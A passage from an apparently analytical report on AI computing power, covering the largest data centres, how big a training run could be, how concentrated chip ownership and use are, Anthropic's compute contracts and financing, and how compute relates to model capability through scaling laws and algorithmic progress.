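| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | – | 0 | 4,143,000; 1,632 MW (2028) | 36 (planned) |

A cluster's electrical power is a poor guide to its compute. Project Rainier has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because its Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt.

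Operating sites differ more in how long they took to build than in size. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2, next to an existing building, in February 2025 and had its first chips running about eight months later, in October. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the company put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Microsoft took two and a half years to complete the first buildings at Atlanta, based on the dates in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026). These dates are approximate because Epoch AI works largely from satellite images and by default assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

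The operating figures are also estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says an estimate of a site's power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the middle rows could easily be wrong. In Abilene, Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) infers the opening of the last two from how long the others took. Prometheus is even harder to measure because Meta put many of its chips in weatherproof tents. One Epoch AI list gave it 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, while the October edition of Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) gave it 536,000.

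### Plans for 2027 and 2028

Most of the computing power at the largest planned sites doesn't exist yet. Hyperion has no working chips, and Fairwater Wisconsin has about a tenth of its planned total. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) forecasts nine more buildings there in 2028, on land that Microsoft was still levelling in May 2026.

Announced capacity exceeds what is being built. *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, a release from the state agency Louisiana Economic Development, puts Hyperion's computing equipment at 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects 1.6 gigawatts and finds no concrete evidence so far for 5 gigawatts at this location alone. However, Fortune (2026) reports that Meta recently bought another 1,400 acres for the project and has formed a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to spend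 up to $27 billion on the campus.

Planned capacity also changes owners and shrinks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI withdrew from an expansion at Abilene after construction had begun. Microsoft now appears as the owner and user of that capacity. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut the projection for a large site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million (*AI data centers updates*, 2026).

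That revision matters because Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projected that Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would return the record to its trend of doubling every seven months around the end of 2027, after a slower period. The trend would reach roughly 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and Hyperion would fall somewhat short of that even if Meta finishes it on time.

### How large a run could be

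Suppose a developer has a cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents and gives all of it to one run for 90 days. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. At 35% utilisation, the total is

500,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This is roughly 65 times the usual estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It is less than three times the largest published estimate, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. *Power & grid demand* cites that figure from Epoch AI's model data. Training partly with 8-bit numbers could as much as double the total. Losing a third of the time to failures would lower the original total to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

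Several sites in the table are larger than this example. If Colossus 2 could work as a single cluster at the same utilisation, it would match GPT-4's training compute in 11 hours and Grok 4's in 11 days. In 90 days it would reach 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the Grok 4 estimate.

### Whether anyone uses a whole cluster for one run

xAI may have come close. The estimate for Grok 4 equals about 84 days of work by all 200,000 chips at Colossus 1, at 35% utilisation. The site reached that size in February 2025, less than five months before the company released the model. The company could have used chips elsewhere, but a run that large would have been hard to fit in if most of Colossus 1 had been busy with something else.

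Published estimates suggest that training GPT-5 used only a small share of OpenAI's computing. The training took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a sixth of the estimate for the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. At 35% utilisation, that fleet could have trained GPT-5 in just over five days. The training estimates are rough because OpenAI doesn't publish the real numbers, but even if they were too low by a factor of three, most of the year's computing would be left for other work.

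The largest sites also have several users or hold only part of a developer's chips. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes a coding tool. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, only 255,000 of them in Abilene. Some sites are hard to use for a single training run. Colossus 1, which Anthropic now rents, contains three types of Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). In a single run, the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones unless engineers divided the work unevenly.

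### What size offers otherwise

A developer can use a very large cluster to run many experiments at once. At the same utilisation as before, 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a GPT-4-sized training run in 32 hours, or a hundred experiments each a hundredth of that size. Most of this benefit comes from the amount of compute rather than from having it in one place, because separate experiments don't exchange data. However, a single pool is easier to divide. Five clusters of 100,000 chips cannot easily run a test that needs 150,000, while one cluster of 500,000 can run three such tests at once.

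Reinforcement learning depends even less on one tight cluster, because a developer can generate the model's attempts at tasks wherever it has chips. But a two-hour attempt takes just as long on a cluster ten times the size. The larger cluster can run ten times as many attempts in that time, so each update to the model is based on more data, but updates are no more frequent. For long tasks, the length of the attempts may therefore limit the pace more than the number of chips does.

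A larger cluster can also shorten a training run. A run using the compute estimated for Grok 4 would take 167 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents and 33 days on 500,000, if utilisation stayed at 35%. The developer would learn four months sooner whether a new design works at full scale, and could use newer methods in the final model. Collecting data and testing the finished model would still take as long as before.

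At least until 2025, developers seem to have preferred larger training runs to shorter ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the training compute of the most notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010, while the performance of the leading supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019. If training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year after 2019, it grew faster than supercomputer performance, so developers must have trained for longer, given each run a larger share of the chips, or used the chips more efficiently.

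## How concentrated AI computing power is

Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, but the five frontier developers with the most compute probably use less than half of the world's total. Nvidia designs the chips for about two-thirds of new capacity, and about three-quarters of the capacity in the best-known dataset of AI supercomputers is in the United States. People cite all of these figures as evidence of concentration, although they separately measure who owns, uses, designs and hosts the chips. In-house chips have made Nvidia less dominant in chip design but have raised the share of chips that the largest companies own.

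### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the few largest holders, usually the top five. It doesn't show how the total is divided among them. The combined share is 70% whether five companies hold 14% each or one holds 50% and the other four hold 5% each.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index captures this difference by squaring each holder's percentage and adding the squares. The five equal companies score 980 and the unequal ones 2,600. The index ranges from close to zero for many tiny holders to 10,000 for a monopoly. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The world's stock of AI chips isn't a market in the legal sense, so that threshold is only a rough guide.

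When cloud companies rent out their chips, use can be more or less concentrated than ownership. Suppose four cloud companies each own a quarter of all chips, which gives an ownership index of 2,500. If each rents all its chips in equal shares to ten different customers, forty users have 2.5% each, and the usage index is 250. But if one developer rents half of every company's chips and the companies use the rest themselves, the usage index is 3,125.

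### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gives a lower share of about two-thirds, up from about 60%, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported "more than 60%". Both Epoch AI estimates show a rise of seven or eight percentage points in under two years.

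Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Epoch AI estimates that almost 4 million of these were TPUs, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the five American companies.

These figures are indirect estimates, because buyers rarely disclose how many chips they have. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, then divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For 2025 this gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's sales, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each and Oracle 7–8%. For in-house chips, Epoch AI simply counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium as Amazon's.

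The same dataset allows a rough calculation of the index. Google has about 25% of the total. Meta's 2.3 million H100-equivalents are about 11.5% of the 20 million that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle share the remaining 34.5 points of the five companies' 71%. If those three hold equal shares, the five companies contribute about 1,150 to the index. If one of the three is nearly as large as Google and the other two have 5% each, the five contribute about 1,400. Other owners hold 29%, which would add about 145 even if each of them had 5%. The index for ownership is therefore probably between 1,150 and 1,550, below the threshold for "highly concentrated" in the American guidelines.

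The calculation omits smuggled chips and the chips that Microsoft and Meta designed themselves, though Epoch AI notes that those two make far fewer than Google and Amazon. It also treats some jointly owned sites as belonging to one company. Epoch AI gives some of xAI's data centres as an example and expects the same to be true of Meta's Hyperion.

### Who uses them

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five frontier developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column below shows each median divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's main estimate of the compute running at the time.

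| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | – | 38% |

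These five developers contribute about 325 to the index for use, far less than the five largest owners contribute to the index for ownership. The full index for use is higher by an unknown amount, because nobody has published a breakdown of the other 62%. Epoch AI's list may also omit some large users, such as Google's search and advertising systems, which might use as much compute as some of the laboratories.

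The shares depend heavily on the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI's figure of 16 million running chips assumes a delay of three months. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used 51% of them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said that this had fallen to "within weeks". Faster installation favours the shorter delay and so the lower share, but the full delay can be longer than the installation time because chip companies sometimes record a sale when they deliver to a server manufacturer.

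In May, before it published the figures in the table, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's running compute and that the five developers together probably used less than half. The newer medians are consistent with these estimates unless the delay is close to half a year. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and including that compute could raise the developers' share of the world total by as much as 5 percentage points.

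The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because the company has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker. It draws partly on an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which would explain why its bill was low relative to its capacity.

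For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, the main uncertainty is how their parent companies divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Gemini for companies. Outside analysts thought Meta split its compute about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025, before it made frontier AI a higher priority.

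The use of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated among the leading developers. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total roughly tripled, so its share rose by about a third. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep gaining share for at least a few years.

### Where they stand

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15%. Companies' share of that performance grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while governments and universities fell behind. These percentages are rough estimates because the dataset covers only a small part of the world's capacity.

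China's 15% is about three times its share in Epoch AI's ownership data. The studies cover different chips and periods, and China's share of ownership has been falling. The studies also count different things. Epoch AI assigns each chip to the country where its owner is headquartered, but American companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent compute in other countries. If a Chinese developer rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, those chips count towards the United States by ownership, Malaysia by location and China by use.

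Smuggling is unlikely to change the concentration of AI computing power much. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite export controls. Even if these were all H100s, 100,000 would be only 0.5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

### What in-house chips change

In-house chips have made chip design much less concentrated. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. These shipments give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,800. If Google and Amazon had bought the same capacity from Nvidia instead, Nvidia would have had 92% of shipments and the index would have been about 8,500.

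Companies that design their own chips still depend on some of the same suppliers. Broadcom helps make Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño and also works with Meta, so several companies that have reduced their dependence on Nvidia now depend on Broadcom. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* reports that analysts at Omdia expect custom chips to sell more units than GPUs as soon as 2028. If they are right, Broadcom could become nearly as hard to avoid as Nvidia has been. TSMC would still make most of the processors, whichever type sells more.

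Google's TPUs have made ownership of AI computing power more concentrated, because Google has kept nearly all of them in its own fleet, while Nvidia sells to many companies. The five largest owners had about 71% of the world's compute, including TPUs equivalent to about 4 million H100s. Without those TPUs, the five would have owned about 10.2 million H100-equivalents, of which Google would have owned about 1 million. If Nvidia had supplied the missing 4 million and sold them in its usual proportions, with a little over 55% going to the same five companies, their share would have been about 62%. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since Google would have bought more GPUs if it had no TPUs.

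Nvidia's customers have become more varied. For much of 2025, four large cloud companies provided about half of its data centre revenue. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, those four and Meta together provided only slightly more than half. Nvidia has a reason to encourage this, because its largest customers are the companies most able to replace its chips with their own.

### Selling chips to a competitor

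Google and Amazon provide huge numbers of their in-house chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with their own. Ownership and use of AI computing power are therefore less concentrated than if the two companies kept the chips for their own laboratories. When Anthropic announced an expanded agreement with Amazon, it said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips. That is roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, or half of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025.

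The registration statement Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public contains the best figures for its future supply of computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the amounts for the three cloud companies from the 2 November version. The Daily Upside gives the Broadcom figure, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarises a Fortune report, gives the SpaceX figure.

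| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161 billion | Five-year leases | Equipment leases, chiefly for TPUs |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
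| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Access to Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns |

The table excludes the $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on further TPU capacity from Google between 2028 and 2031. About 70% of the amounts in the table would go to Google, Amazon and Broadcom, the companies behind the two main lines of in-house chips. Some of that money will pay for Nvidia GPUs in Google's and Amazon's clouds, so the share for in-house chips is below 70%.

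Press reports give very different totals for these commitments. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* used an earlier, confidential version of the filing, in which Google's minimum was $111.1 billion and Microsoft's $31.4 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that MarketWatch later arrived at $807 billion by adding firm commitments to spending that might never happen. The total is $895.4 billion in the amended filing of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the one of 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of the latest total, about 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027. The commitments are therefore a much better guide to which companies Anthropic will depend on than to how much compute it will soon have.

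Google and Amazon gain a great deal from supplying Anthropic, a competitor. Spread evenly over the contract, Google's minimum is worth about $16.5 billion a year by Sean's calculation, and Google would lose much of that if it cut Anthropic off. But when chips are scarce, supplying Anthropic leaves fewer TPUs for Google DeepMind. An industry analyst cited by Epoch AI claims that TPU shortages have forced Google to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

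Anthropic treats the arrangement as a risk. It told investors that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic could suffer if any of them cut its compute or raised the price. To reduce this risk, it has built software that distributes work across Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. This gives it some bargaining power, though less than it would have without minimum payments.

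Other companies use competitors' chips on a smaller scale. Meta has rented capacity from Google's cloud since late 2025, and OpenAI has agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027, which would let them own the chips instead of renting them. This would make ownership less concentrated, particularly if the buyers included smaller cloud companies, but Amazon has not yet shown how many it can sell.

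### Suppliers that finance their customers

Direct sales of TPUs have begun. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Ironwood racks from Broadcom in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom*. Few developers can pay such sums in advance, so suppliers increasingly help arrange financing.

In the $34.5 billion arrangement described earlier, a separate company owns the TPU racks that Anthropic leases, and the racks serve as collateral. Epoch AI reports that the lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as racks arrive, to keep the debt from growing much faster than the equipment backing it. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and its guarantee is reportedly limited to $29 billion.

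The arrangement shows why ownership figures may become less useful. It covers more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google provided up to a million TPUs with a similar power draw. A million Ironwood TPUs would equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, as much as Meta's whole fleet at the end of 2025. The chips in the arrangement would formally belong to a financing company that develops no AI and runs no cloud, so ownership would look less concentrated even though a single frontier developer would be using all of them.

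Anthropic and Broadcom announced a larger deal in October 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, another summary of a Fortune report, four financial firms will fund a new company that buys $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the remaining debt. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom's total liability could reach about $43 billion.

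Broadcom may also lend to Anthropic directly by buying up to $42 billion of its convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. A $1 billion note would therefore grow to about $1.54 billion in five years. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price.

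This kind of financing helps in-house chips compete with Nvidia, which makes similar offers. It may be necessary. An analyst at KBRA, a credit rating agency, points out that a lender who repossesses TPUs would have more trouble renting them out again than one who repossesses GPUs, because fewer companies can use TPUs. A guarantee from Broadcom or Google offsets that risk for the lender. Only a very large supplier can offer such a guarantee, which makes it harder for a small chip company to win the same customers, even with a better chip.

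Lending can also give a supplier influence over its customer. Anthropic acknowledged that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest", according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. After certain defaults, much of what Anthropic owes on its leases could come due at once, and its use of Broadcom's loan to pay could be limited. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

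Anthropic's suppliers have influence over it mainly because it needs more chips, but they do not formally control it. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12%. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the partners due to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering, but Anthropic's seven founders would keep 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

### What competition authorities have found

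In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied three of these relationships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received equity and certain rights to revenue, consultation or control, and that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could restrict other companies' access to compute and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. They described these as risks to watch and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

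Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a full merger investigation. It did not believe that Google had gained material influence over Anthropic. In July 2025, a separate British inquiry into cloud computing found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British spending on rented computing infrastructure and that both had significant market power. It recommended that the authority consider special rules for them.

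The companies disputed the concerns. Google said that Anthropic was free to use other cloud companies and did so. Amazon argued that its investment in Anthropic increased competition in AI by helping a new company enter the market. Amazon and Microsoft rejected the cloud inquiry's conclusions, citing heavy investment and rapid change in the industry.

Anthropic's later contracts support Google's point about exclusivity, since Anthropic now buys from at least five large suppliers and uses four types of chip. They also support the American staff's concern about switching costs, because Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a combined $231 billion or more even if it finds better chips elsewhere. The British authority made its merger decisions before Anthropic agreed to the minimum payments or to Broadcom's loans, so those decisions are a weak guide to the newer arrangements.

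## How far more computing power produces more capable models

Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers make sense only if it can turn compute into revenue or better models. More compute raises revenue fairly directly, since a company with more chips can serve more customers. Its effect on model quality is less certain. Developers can use a formula to predict part of the benefit of a larger training run, but OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the model before it, and Meta and xAI have owned some of the largest chip fleets without keeping a lead.

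### Larger training runs

In pre-training, usually the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Developers measure its error as the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the loss L closely followed a simple formula, known as a scaling law:

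L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the model's stored numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training tokens, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. A developer gets the lowest loss from a given amount of computing by raising N and D at roughly the same rate.

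The researchers' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the second term is 0.084 and the third is 0.163, so the loss is 1.937. To make good use of twice the compute, a developer would multiply both N and D by about 1.41. The two terms would then fall to 0.074 and 0.148, which would lower the loss to 1.912. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token would rise from 14.4% to 14.8%.

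The drop is small because most of the loss is the 1.69 that training can't remove. Each doubling of compute cuts the rest by about 10%, so a thousandfold increase still leaves about a third of it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) corrects mistakes in the original fit and gives a cut of about 12% per doubling. With either estimate, a developer whose compute stops growing also stops getting these gains.

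A developer can't use the formula to predict what a model will be able to do. A small fall in loss can come with a large gain on a test, because the tokens that depend on knowledge or reasoning are a small part of ordinary text. The table below therefore compares training compute with scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing earns 25%. The test is too easy for current models, but the table covers earlier ones, about which developers published more. The scores come from published papers, and the compute for GPT-4 is an outside estimate.

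| Model | Developer, year | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 44% |
| Gopher | DeepMind, 2021 | 5 × 10²³ | 60% |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, 2022 | 6 × 10²³ | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta, 2023 | 0.8 × 10²³ | 45% |
| Llama 2 13B | Meta, 2023 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 55% |
| Llama 2 34B | Meta, 2023 | 4 × 10²³ | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta, 2023 | 8 × 10²³ | 69% |
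| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 200 × 10²³ | 86% |

The four Llama 2 models are the best evidence here that compute itself makes a model more capable. Meta trained them on the same two trillion tokens with nearly the same methods, so they differ mainly in size. Ten times the compute raised the score from 45% to 69%.

Other rows show that results also depend heavily on method. Llama 2 13B beat GPT-3 by 11 points with half the compute, after three years of improvements in data and training. Chinchilla used only slightly more compute than Gopher, but DeepMind made it a quarter of Gopher's size and trained it on nearly five times as much text.

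Nobody outside the companies can make such clean comparisons for today's frontier models. Outsiders can only observe that compute and capability have grown together. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown four to five times a year, though the estimate includes little data on closed models since early 2025. This parallel growth is weak evidence by itself that compute caused the gains, because the companies were also hiring researchers and buying better data. Some forecasters still model the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) as a direct result of compute growth.

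### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers now put a lot of compute into post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, and reinforcement learning is the part that has grown most. In pre-training the model gets a correction at every token, while in reinforcement learning it may get a single score for an attempt thousands of tokens long. The model therefore learns less from each operation, though it can learn to solve problems whose solutions are not in any text. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. To convert operations into dollars, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and much less for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text.

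When OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and with the logarithm of the compute the model used to think about each problem. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the charts, so outsiders couldn't work out how much a given gain required.

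Extra inference can help even without any further training. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 64% with twenty attempts and over 99% with a hundred. In practice the gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The method requires a reliable way to identify a correct answer. Software tests and formal proofs provide one, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan. The developer also pays for the extra inference on every task, whereas it pays for a training run once.

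### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments and other research rather than for training the models it released. Epoch AI worked this out from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. But OpenAI spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles that year's research spending to $2 billion and brings total research and development, including training, to $5 billion.

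It then estimated the cost of the final training runs. It assumed that the largest, GPT-4.5, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives about $400 million. GPT-4o, the o-series reasoning models, the Sora video model and others add relatively little, and the total comes to 9.6% of research and development.

The accounting assumption has little effect on the result. The share falls to 8% if OpenAI spread the research cost over three years, and is 12% if it didn't spread the cost at all. A bigger concern is that the documents date from September 2024 and include some forecasts. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion, because the roughly $4.5 billion that didn't go to final runs would have paid for about eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5.

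Final training runs also took a minority of research compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed that spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI compared it with the estimated cost of their released models. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving MiniMax's video models out of the final runs lowers its share to about 12%.

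Anthropic also uses most of its compute internally. Using Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and some estimates of their own, Downing calculated that at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 (at least $5.9 billion) went to research and internal use, and at most 27% (at most $2.4 billion) went to serving customers. Research and internal use includes final training runs, experiments and presumably staff use of Claude models at work.

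Anthropic made this choice while it was short of chips. The updated filing describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About half of its $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter was for short-term capacity, which the company described as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts. A company that gives most of its chips to research while it has unserved customers must expect a lot from it. Its managers see results that outsiders don't, so their judgement deserves some weight, although they may also be spending because they fear falling behind.

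Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

### Separating compute from better methods

Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted a modified scaling law to more than 200 models published between 2012 and 2023. The modified law counts each unit of compute for more in later years, at a rate chosen to fit the measured losses. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to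 5.3-fold.

*Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a halving time of nine months for image recognition, with an even wider range of 4 to 25 months. In both fields, training runs grew as methods improved, so statistics alone can't separate their effects well. Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the recent gains in language models to larger training runs and the rest to methods.

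If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, the combined effect is equivalent to increasing compute about 11-fold a year. On these figures, a developer whose compute stopped growing would still improve at somewhat less than half its previous rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that methods would keep improving at the same speed without more compute, which there is good reason to doubt.

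Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing important innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others taken from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. Together these explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain.

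They then compared methods at several sizes. In small models, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a modest advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, and the advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the scale of frontier models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the removable loss falls as C^−0.05 with an old method and as C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is compute, and both methods reach the same loss with some small amount of compute. If the new method used a thousand times that amount, the old method would need about four times as much compute as the new one to match its loss. If the new method used a million times that amount, the old one would need about sixteen times as much. A researcher who tested both methods only on small models would see almost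 no difference between them.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what economists and forecasters count as algorithmic progress came from having enough compute to benefit from a good idea. A developer with few chips would gain less from the same ideas and might not recognise the best ones. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across a huge range of scales and rely mainly on a single transition that happened years ago. They found little dependence on scale for many of the other innovations they tested.

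### Cases where more compute didn't win

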